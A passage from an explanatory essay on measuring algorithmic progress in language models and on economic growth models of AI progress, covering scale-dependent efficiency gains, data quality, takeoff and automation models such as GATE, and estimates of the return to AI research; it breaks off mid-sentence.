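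Multiplying such gains exaggerates their total. When the team reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate results implied 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original. They also found the modern Transformer 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017. Adding published estimates for everything they couldn't test, including better data, brings the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

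To find it, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. Both learned from the same web text, and the team tuned the learning rate for each. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Epoch AI reports that the first version of the paper showed the same pattern, with a gain of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. With the revised exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase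 in compute. The Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern version, so the smaller inventions save about the same factor of compute at any scale.

A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also matters more in large runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by switching to the Chinchilla approach, which gives almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7x at 10²³. The earlier mistake therefore wasted very little compute in the small runs where researchers could have noticed it most easily.

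The paper takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Extrapolating the fitted curves to that scale gives a 352x efficiency gain for the move from LSTMs to Transformers under the Kaplan recipe. Multiplying by 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6x for improvements that don't depend on scale gives a total of about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The average rate is 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the 2024 estimate.

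### How one invention can look like many

On a chart with the logarithm of training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, an old design and a new one might each follow a rising straight line. The horizontal gap between the lines is the new design's gain in efficiency. If the new design saves the same factor of compute at every scale, its line is parallel to the old one and to its left. If it saves a larger factor in larger runs, its line is steeper and the gap widens to the right.

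Suppose every developer switches to the new design in year 0 and nobody invents anything afterwards, but training compute keeps growing 5x a year. Developers move up the steeper line, and the gap between the two lines widens every year. In this example, the lines meet at one unit of compute and the new line is 1.4 times as steep as the old one, close to the ratio of 0.093 to 0.067.

| Year | Compute used | Compute the old design would need | Gain over the old design | Gain over the design of year 0 |
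| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 630 | 6.3x | 1x |
| 1 | 500 | 6,000 | 12x | 1x |
| 2 | 2,500 | 57,000 | 23x | 1x |
| 3 | 12,500 | 544,000 | 44x | 1x |

Algorithms improve 1.9x a year when measured against the old design, but not at all when measured against the new one. If compute stopped growing, that 1.9x improvement would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues find the same contrast with their own curves. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, gains about 63 per cent a year over LSTMs but has a constant 2x advantage over ordinary Transformers.

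Fitting an equation with a time trend can make this look like steady invention. The equation has only one exponent for all models, so the recent large models do better than it predicts, and the time trend absorbs the difference. The fixed-capability method is much less prone to this error. In the example, the compute needed for any particular capability drops once, in year 0, and then stays the same. Scale dependence could therefore explain much of the 2024 estimate, but it can't easily explain why the compute needed for a fixed score kept falling between 2023 and 2025, long after the switch to Transformers.

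### How far the curves can be extended

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest LSTMs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their curve to 2023 budgets extends it by about five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs that were several generations old. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

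The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect more serious errors from other sources. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have improved the LSTM curve. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter, which is less than 0.007, can move the total from 3,360x to anywhere between 485x and 35,860x, even if the curves still pass through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these cases, so that conclusion is more certain than the total.

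At 10²³ FLOP, the first version gave a total gain of over 20,000x, which seemed to explain nearly all of the 2024 estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this as suspicious because the paper had left out several real improvements, such as methods for handling long texts, that should have accounted for some of the gain. The revised version stops at 2023 budgets and falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that the omitted improvements could help explain.

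Evidence from other groups is mixed. The paper cites a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, but other studies it cites found little change in scaling exponents between designs. Nobody has published a comparison of Transformers and LSTMs near frontier scale.

### Better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the gains to changes in training data instead. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions designed to improve its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Millidge also considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading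 name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because it suggests better algorithms.

Surge AI, which sells labelled data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that the companies expect data to help, but not how much compute it saves.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining model recipes and datasets from different years. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets range from pages linked on Reddit to a recent collection filtered by a model trained to predict which text will help. Most of the improvement came from the data. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* notes that the experiment was fairly small and covered only initial training. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models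 mattered much less.

Their result fits well with the LSTM experiments. All the recipes they compared came after the move to Transformers, and at small scale the later components reduced compute by a factor of only 1.33 when tested together. Almost any improvement in data would outweigh that saving. The Chinchilla correction would matter more in a larger experiment.

It is less clear that data can account for the whole residual. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset saved 10x, by its makers' estimate, but most older web datasets were within 3x of one another. The 2025 estimate is 5x with distilled models and 6x without them, so they don't seem to drive it, although outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues also found that models scored 0.12 capability units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on ones they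 don't, a difference that could be due to chance. Narrow preparation for particular tests is therefore unlikely to explain several years of progress, but better maths and code data would raise scores on both kinds of benchmark.

Nanochat, an open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this measured 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (6x), learning algorithms (5x), tuning to the hardware (2.5x) and data (8x), though the split is a guess. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

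The two explanations fit different estimates. Better data should matter most where researchers measure capability with benchmarks, as they have for models since 2023. The 2024 paper measured loss on ordinary text, where training on exam questions helps less and the steeper scaling of Transformers shows up directly. Epoch AI also favours better data as the explanation for the year to early 2026, when capability rose with little growth in training compute.

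### What qualifies as a stylised fact

Between 2012 and 2025, the training compute needed to match an existing leading language model probably fell by roughly 2x a year or more. The central estimates from loss, benchmark scores and the nanochat case all support this, though some of the intervals extend below 2x. The fall is evidence against any growth model in which capability depends only on the amount of compute.

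The statement has to specify leading models, because the gain from algorithms is smaller at low compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms brought a gain of perhaps 20x over about a decade, or 1.35x a year, which is less than the 32x they allow for hardware improvements over ten years.

No particular rate of algorithmic progress, whether 3x or 10x, qualifies as a stylised fact. A constant rate doesn't qualify either, because the methods that produce an average assume exponential progress or fit a straight line to a few points. The experiments suggest long periods of small gains between rare large ones. A modeller who needs a number could use Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x and check whether each value, together with k and the growth of compute, reproduces the measured rise in capability.

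Scale dependence is a promising candidate for a stylised fact because it would rule out models that multiply compute by an efficiency term that depends only on time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that many past improvements to pretraining were scale-dependent, and treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress. But the direct evidence for language models comes mainly from one team's small experiments and a single change of architecture. Training both architectures at 10²⁰ FLOP would be a much better test, and would cost very little compared with a frontier run.

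## Writing a growth model of AI progress

A growth model connects the measured trends with equations. A minimal model needs three, for training compute, capability and algorithms. Larger models add data, automation and investment decisions. Each equation is meant to reproduce some fact, but a model doesn't explain a trend that the modeller put in as an assumption. In a model with dozens of parameters, it is easy to lose track of which trends were assumed.

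### Compute and capability

The training compute T of a frontier run equals the spending on it, I, times the compute that each dollar buys, H:

T = I × H

The model should reproduce the growth of compute since 2020, which is about 5x a year. The measured growth rates for spending (I, 3.5x) and chips (H, 1.49x) multiply to roughly that. But the equation is an accounting identity, so it would hold whatever the growth rates were. To explain why compute grows, a modeller has to add reasons why I and H grow.

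H also depends on how long chips stay in use, because a buyer pays for a chip once and then runs it for years. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a 2023 forecast of when AI could transform the economy, sets a chip's useful life at 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly improvement in chip speed. If chips improve by 30 per cent a year, owners replace them after three years. If chips stop improving, owners keep them for twelve, so each dollar eventually buys four times as many operations from a chip of the same speed. In this model, a halt in chip improvement therefore raises compute per dollar at first, before the lack of faster chips leaves it lower than it would have been.

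Capability C depends on effective compute, A × T. A convenient form is:

C = k × ln(A × T) + constant

Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T. The growth model needs to reproduce the ECI scores of the best AI models, which have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Because C depends on the logarithm of A × T, it rises in a straight line if A × T grows by a constant factor each year. The values of k and that factor affect only the slope. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k at about 6.5, from a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. At that value, ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points.

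Multiplying A by T also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute in every run. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that the factor varies. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, until compute grows too.

### Adding data

With only A and T in the equation, a developer who runs out of text loses nothing. A loss equation like the one from the Chinchilla work separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

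loss = L₀ + a ÷ N^p + b ÷ D^q

L₀ is the loss no model can avoid, and the other two terms make up the avoidable loss. Epoch AI uses the Chinchilla team's central estimates of 0.34 for p and 0.28 for q.

Training compute (T) is about 6 × N × D, so a developer has to divide any increase in compute between parameters (N) and data (D). The loss is lowest if N grows in proportion to T^(q/(p+q)) and D in proportion to T^(p/(p+q)). With these estimates the exponents are 0.45 and 0.55, so if training compute grows 5x a year, parameters should grow 2.1x and data 2.4x (own arithmetic). This rate of data growth is close to the 2.5x a year that would take GPT-3's dataset to 30 trillion tokens in five years, but well below the long-run rate of 3.7x.

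If developers follow this rule, the avoidable loss falls in proportion to T^(−0.154), or 22 per cent a year. Douglas and Verstyuk note that when p and q are nearly equal, the exponent is about half of either.

The next table compares this case with one where a developer has no new data and puts all additional compute into a larger model. In both cases, compute grows 5x a year and the avoidable loss starts at 100.

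| Year | Training compute | Avoidable loss, data growing 2.4x a year | Avoidable loss, data fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 78 | 81 |
| 2 | 25 | 61 | 70 |
| 3 | 125 | 48 | 64 |
| Limit | – | 0 | 55 |

After one year, the data shortage makes a difference of only three points, which a modeller could easily mistake for noise. But if the amount of data stays fixed, the avoidable loss can never fall below 55, however much compute the developer buys.

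Better algorithms might relax this limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues for the view that most algorithmic progress works as if it multiplied the data. If so, a fixed stock of text would behave like a growing one. But if, as Millidge argues, most of the measured progress came from better data, then A and D overlap, and a model with separate growth rates for the two counts some improvement twice. A modeller who adds D to the equation therefore needs an estimate of A that excludes gains from better data, which most published estimates include.

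### Research and algorithms

The equation for algorithms comes from Jones's 1995 model. The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on research effort R and on the efficiency already achieved:

yearly gain in A = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ only sets the units. λ is the elasticity of the gain with respect to research effort. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the gain, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. β describes how past progress affects further progress. When β is 0, the gain is proportional to A, as in the 1990 models that Jones rejected. When β is 1, the same effort adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage gain falls. When β is above 1, the absolute gain also shrinks.

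Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

On a balanced growth path this rate is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That requires R^λ and A^β to grow by the same factor each year. Taking logarithms, λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A, so:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R

These are logarithmic growth rates. If λ/β is 1 and research effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. If λ/β is one half, efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, every year.

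When β is positive, A tends to return to this path after a disturbance. If A has been growing too fast, A^β outpaces R^λ and the growth rate falls. If A has been growing too slowly, the opposite happens.

The equation can reproduce what Jones found in national statistics, where research effort rose for decades but the growth rate didn't. What it should reproduce for AI is less clear, because it has the least data behind it of the three basic equations. The evidence supports efficiency gains of roughly 2x a year or more but doesn't show that the rate is constant, and there is no public data series for research effort.

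Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the model by assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. The table shows the equation's results in yearly steps, with θ = 2 and both R and A starting at 1. If research effort keeps tripling, A triples every year as well. In the last two columns, research effort stays at 9 from year 2 onward.

| Start of year | A, if R keeps tripling | A, if R stops at 9 (λ = β = 1) | A, if R stops at 9 (λ = β = ½) |
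| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 45 | 58 |
| 5 | 243 | 63 | 104 |

The two pairs of parameters give identical results while research effort triples, because balanced growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β. Their forecasts diverge once research effort stops growing, and by year 5 one is 65 per cent above the other. A modeller therefore can't use data from a period of steady growth to tell which pair is right, even though the difference matters in a slowdown.

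The same problem affects the whole model. In steady growth the three equations reduce to one:

yearly rise in C = k × (growth of I + growth of H + (λ ÷ β) × growth of R)

With k at 6.5, λ/β at 1, research effort tripling, and the measured growth in spending and chips, capability should rise about 18 points a year, but the measured rise is 14. Lowering either k to 5.1 or λ/β to 0.46 removes the gap (own arithmetic), and the capability trend alone isn't enough to tell which is right. We have some reason to suspect that k is too high, since a regression across different developers can attribute the effect of better algorithms to compute.

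R includes the labour of AI systems. If that labour depends on capability, the model contains a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves the algorithms. Growth can still be balanced with this loop. Aghion and colleagues study a case where machines take over a constant share of the remaining research tasks every year. Researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so their effective number grows at a constant rate even if nobody new joins. The balanced growth formula still holds, with this rate added to the growth rate of the number of researchers.

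### From output back to investment

So far, the growth of spending has come from outside the model. Economists usually make investment depend on output, and AI progress then feeds back on itself in a second way:

1. More capable AI raises output.
2. Higher output pays for more investment.
3. Investment buys compute for training, experiments and inference.
4. More compute makes AI more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that output here can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The feedback loop works sooner for a company, because a single developer whose revenue doubles can buy many more chips without moving their price much, whereas the whole world can't double its chip purchases without building factories. More output may also generate more data, which is another way it could speed up AI progress.

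The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If investment rises in proportion to output, the branch through training compute is enough to make the loop accelerate, without better algorithms, when one per cent more training compute eventually raises output by more than one per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around 3x a year at AI companies. If effective compute grows 15x a year and all the new revenue comes from higher capability, the elasticity is ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 0.41 (own arithmetic), which is well below 1.

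The calculation leaves out investors' expectations. Leading developers pay for much of their compute with outside money, so their budgets depend on the revenue that investors expect in several years. A model that uses current revenue in step 2 would understate spending during a boom and could miss a sudden drop in spending. The alternative is to let investment depend on expected returns, which requires assumptions about what investors believe.

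### Models that take their inputs as given

Douglas and Verstyuk's model explains papers, patents and benchmark results, taking the growth of computing capital and the number of researchers as given. It has no investment decision and no equation for algorithms. To measure computing capital, they divide each year's American investment in computers by the price of a FLOP per second, add up the years and subtract depreciation. For researchers, they count people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both series cover far more than AI, which is not a problem if AI's share of each stays constant.

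The compute share of 0.20 is the part of the research industry's output that doesn't go to payroll. It equals the elasticity of research output with respect to computing capital only if markets are competitive and managers minimise costs. The share also depends heavily on the choice of industry, and for the whole American economy capital's share is about 0.45. If computing capital doubles every two years, all else equal, research output doubles every ten years with a share of 0.20 and every 4.4 years with a share of 0.45.

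The assumption that AI uses a constant share of computing looks doubtful on the paper's own evidence. The revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, predicted output in 2022 would be 43 per cent higher, since the elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.2 and 6 to the power 0.2 is 1.43. Because the elasticity is so low, even a large error in compute has a limited effect on predicted output, but the model is also of little use for studying the effect of a boom in AI chips.

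Over five decades, growth in the computing capital of all American computers came almost entirely from cheaper hardware. In a handful of frontier training runs since 2020, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. These findings are compatible because they cover different computers and periods. It would therefore be a mistake to model frontier AI with a chip-driven growth rate taken from the longer series.

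Epoch AI's Direct Approach explains even less about the inputs, since it extrapolates all of them. Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows at a rate based on past runs until it nears a ceiling. The ceiling is a share of world output, somewhere between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent, which at the model's figure for 2023 output means between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. The same formula slows both spending and algorithms:

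value = limit × (1 − e^(−trend ÷ limit))

While the trend is far below the limit, the value follows it closely. When the trend reaches the limit, the value is at 63 per cent of it and rising slowly.

The model starts with algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, a rate taken from a study of computer vision. Epoch AI adjusts this rate for other kinds of AI with a multiplier based on a poll of its staff. The model compares effective compute with the amount that a transformative AI would need. It estimates that amount by using the Chinchilla equation to calculate how low the loss must be before a human judge needs thousands of tokens to tell the AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The central range for the number of tokens, 2,000 to 222,000, also comes from a staff poll.

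The model simulates thousands of histories with randomly drawn parameters to estimate a probability for every year. The median date is 2029, though Epoch AI warned that this was not its overall view. The model takes as given the trends that other models try to explain, so its only real output is the date when those trends cross a threshold. That date depends on which trend the modeller extends. In October 2023, for example, Epoch AI changed its growth rate for spending because it had come to prefer the trend in all significant training runs to that in the very largest.

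### Models with automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, connects compute to the share of human work AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues call it an early formal model of how AI progress might take off. In the framework Davidson describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. The framework drew on *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Open Philanthropy report that forecast AI from the amount of compute it might need. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and put the model online so that users could enter their own parameters.

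The main result, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports, is that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. If effective compute grew 15x a year, it would increase by 3.5 orders of magnitude in three years. In a model where growth speeds up, the increase over the same period could be larger.

Davidson wanted to know whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly or follow years of slightly weaker systems. His model assumes continuity, so it can produce a very fast transition but not a jump. The absence of a jump is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

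*GATE* (2025), a larger model from Epoch AI, adopts Davidson's main device, the FLOP gap. The gap is the number of orders of magnitude between the effective compute at which AI begins to automate many more tasks and the effective compute at which it can do all of them. Between these two points, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose AI can already do 10 per cent of tasks, full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. The share stays at 10 per cent until effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP, then rises to 55 per cent at 10³⁴ FLOP, half-way through the gap. If effective compute grows 15x a year, going from 10 per cent to full automation takes 3.4 years. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, it takes 6.8 years.

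In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, research on chips and research on algorithms to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner knows how much automation each choice will bring, and will give up consumption now to fund a larger training run if it would automate valuable tasks. Investment in AI therefore follows expected returns, and the model doesn't need a spending trend as an input.

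Several equations limit how fast this can go:

- Chips and algorithms both improve according to the Jones law, with research spending in place of research effort. Progress slows as each nears a ceiling. Half-way there, in orders of magnitude, it runs at half the speed it would have without a ceiling.
- The stock of chips loses about 30 per cent a year to wear and obsolescence.
- Faster expansion costs more per chip, since new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.
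- Better chips add only to new purchases, while better algorithms raise the effective compute of every chip already installed.

Automation raises output by adding digital workers to the tasks AI can do. *GATE* treats tasks as complements, so a shortage in one task limits how much the others add to output. The model offers only two options for displaced people: they all move to the remaining tasks, or they all leave work. The choice matters most when AI labour is plentiful in automated tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and AI can do 90 per cent of them, the effective supply of labour rises 100-fold under the first option but only tenfold under the second (own arithmetic).

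The planner also introduces bias by investing more than a market would. A company that invents a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit, because others copy the algorithm, whereas the planner counts the full benefit. Users can correct for this by making the planner underestimate the returns to research. They can also make it unsure whether automation will stall before reaching 100 per cent, which delays investment.

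*GATE* leaves out data and doesn't let AI automate research directly, and both omissions matter for anyone using it to study AI progress. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, so the slow feedback loop through output is included but the faster one through AI labour is not.

### Assumed trends and explained ones

| Model | Takes as given | Explains | Main data | Regularity it assumes |
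| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Computing capital, number of researchers | Papers, patents, benchmark results | US official statistics, publications, benchmarks | AI's share of computing is constant |
| Direct Approach | Growth of spending, chips and algorithms | The date when compute passes a threshold | Past training costs, chip speeds, vision models, staff polls | Past growth continues until it nears a ceiling |
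| Davidson | How capability responds to compute and algorithms | How quickly AI goes from some jobs to all | Compute requirements in the style of *Biological Anchors* | Capability rises continuously |
| *GATE* | The automation curve, returns to research, ceilings | Investment, compute, algorithms, automation, output | Published estimates; the share of world output spent on compute | Automation rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute |

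A modeller can also assume a fact by calibrating the model to it. *GATE* has no direct measurement of the fraction of tasks AI can do today, so it sets the starting fraction to make the planner's spending on compute match the share of GDP that the world currently spends. This guarantees that the model agrees with current spending. The growth of spending in later years is a result of the model, and a user could fairly compare it with what companies go on to spend.

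In the Direct Approach, by contrast, a correct forecast of training compute in 2026 would show only that the trend had continued. That would count in favour of the extrapolation, but it would not explain why developers spend more each year.

### Few parameters or many

Douglas and Verstyuk fit only one number for each output series, which sets its level, and justify this partly by their small sample. With so little to adjust, a mismatch in growth rates would be visible. For example, if output had grown as fast as computing capital, no choice of level would have made the model fit.

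However, rigid models are useful for few questions. A minimal model with a fixed growth rate for spending can't show what happens when investors lose confidence or chip factories fall behind. Details such as adjustment costs and ceilings have little effect while every trend is smooth, so they are hard to test against past data, but they may determine what happens when growth slows. Epoch AI made the related point about the Direct Approach that purely extrapolative models may give too much weight to very late dates, compared with models that represent the economics behind the trends. One likely reason is that an extrapolated budget doesn't grow faster when AI starts to pay off.

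In a detailed model, the user's assumptions can determine the answer. In *GATE*, a small FLOP gap gives rapid automation and a large one gives gradual automation, and nobody has measured the gap. The model is therefore good for working out what an assumed gap implies, but poor for testing the assumption. The adjustable settings would be less of a worry if each came from separate evidence, as the compute share does in Douglas and Verstyuk's model, rather than from staff polls or a choice made because the results look sensible.

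A model's purpose should determine how much it includes. When the goal is to explain the trends since 2020, the three basic equations already have more unknowns than the data can determine, because a change in k can offset a change in λ/β. Adding an automation curve would introduce more unknowns without better explaining compute or capability. But a model of how a limit on electricity would affect AI investment must include investment. In that case, it is sensible to run the model across the whole plausible range of the unmeasured parameters and report which conclusions hold throughout.

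## Estimating the return to research and AI's contribution to it

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the growth equation for algorithms, which compares the effect of more research effort with the growing difficulty of further progress. On a balanced growth path, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so a modeller can estimate it from those two trends. For example, if efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, the return is 1.58 (ln 3 ÷ ln 2).

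The return to research would matter most if AI systems did all the research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms further. Progress would speed up if the return were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Nobody has yet measured the return well enough to tell which it is.

### Adding up research effort

Researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers have no common unit, so Cunningham and colleagues average the inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a company minimising its costs will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity.

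Suppose the number of researchers grows 2.3x a year and compute grows 4x. If a company spends equally on both, its research effort grows 3.0x a year, the square root of 2.3 × 4. Effort grows 2.6x if 80 per cent of spending goes to researchers, and 3.6x if 20 per cent does. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the return would be 1.16 with the 80 per cent share and 0.86 with the 20 per cent share (own arithmetic).

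AI companies don't publish these shares, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year. They base this on yearly growth of 2x to 3x in staff at frontier companies, including people who do no research, and about 3.3x in the world's AI chips.

The assumption may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share can't have been above 1 per cent at the start. But if coding inference now had a weight of 10 per cent and everything else still tripled each year, research effort would be growing almost 7x a year (own arithmetic). An economy or company undergoing such a change is not on a balanced growth path, so dividing the two growth rates no longer gives the return.

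### Estimates from chess to language models

In an early study of a narrower field, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how researchers and capital produce ideas in two computer vision tasks. They found that capital matters notably more there than in traditional research. If that holds for language models, the elasticity of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from American research organisations is too low for AI.

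Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed methods for estimating the return to research and applied them to several kinds of software, including the open-source chess program Stockfish, which has needed less and less computation for a given playing strength since 2013. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, quoted their central estimate for chess as 0.83 and derived a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from their standard error.

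Even in chess, a relatively simple case, it is hard to decide whose effort to count. The count could include just the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count can grow far faster because it starts from a low base, which makes the return to research look lower. Erdil and colleagues also say that a measure of effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Often they could not find a measure that did.

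Dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort can also mislead when effort grows unevenly. If a team stays the same size and keeps making discoveries, its effort growth is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true return.

In 2025 researchers turned to AI itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the return between 1 and 4, by Tadepalli's account. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research, using the number of people who published papers as their measure of effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

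| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | – |
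| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the statistically estimated intervals in the table lies wholly above 1. It may be too high, because training compute grew quickly throughout the period. As Chan and colleagues point out, some algorithmic gains appeared only because developers were training larger models, so the return would be lower if compute stood still. However, most estimates leave out the gains from post-training, which biases them downward.

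Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone is enough to span most of the range of estimates in the table. If research effort triples every year, algorithmic progress of 2x a year gives a return of 0.63, while Anson Ho's best guess of 10x gives 2.1 (own arithmetic). Even the rough claim that the return to research exceeds 1 is therefore too uncertain to count as a stylised fact.

### What steady growth hides

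We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from data on steady growth, but their separate values determine how quickly progress responds when the growth of research effort changes. For example, a model with λ = β = 0.5 and one with λ = β = 2 both have a return of 1, but progress responds at different speeds in the two models.

Writing *g* for the growth rate of efficiency, the growth equation implies:

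yearly change in g = g × (λ × growth of R − β × g)

Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of research effort halves, so that effort grows 1.73x a year instead of 3x. In both models, efficiency growth eventually settles at 1.73x a year. The table shows how fast efficiency is growing at each date on the way there (own arithmetic).

| Years after the change | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
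| 0 | 3.00x | 3.00x |
| 1 | 2.43x | 1.93x |
| 2 | 2.16x | 1.79x |
| 3 | 2.02x | 1.75x |
| 5 | 1.88x | 1.73x |
| Limit | 1.73x | 1.73x |

Half of the slowdown happens in a little over four months with the higher elasticities and in about eighteen months with the lower ones. After five years, efficiency has risen 22-fold in the first case and 48-fold in the second.

Erdil and colleagues show that a modeller needs efficiency measurements from at least four dates to estimate λ, β and the constant that sets the units, and more if the data are noisy. Four dates on a balanced growth path wouldn't be enough, because they all give the same ratio. Useful observations come from periods when research effort sped up or slowed down.

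The same gap in knowledge affects forecasts of a speed-up. Chan and colleagues consider a developer whose research is fully automated by AI, with no shortage of compute or data. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β), or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. Halving both elasticities leaves the return at 1.39 but increases the 17 months to about 32 (own arithmetic).

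The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because growth models usually cap λ at 1. With λ above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the yearly gain.

### Can researchers replace compute?

More AI researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as:

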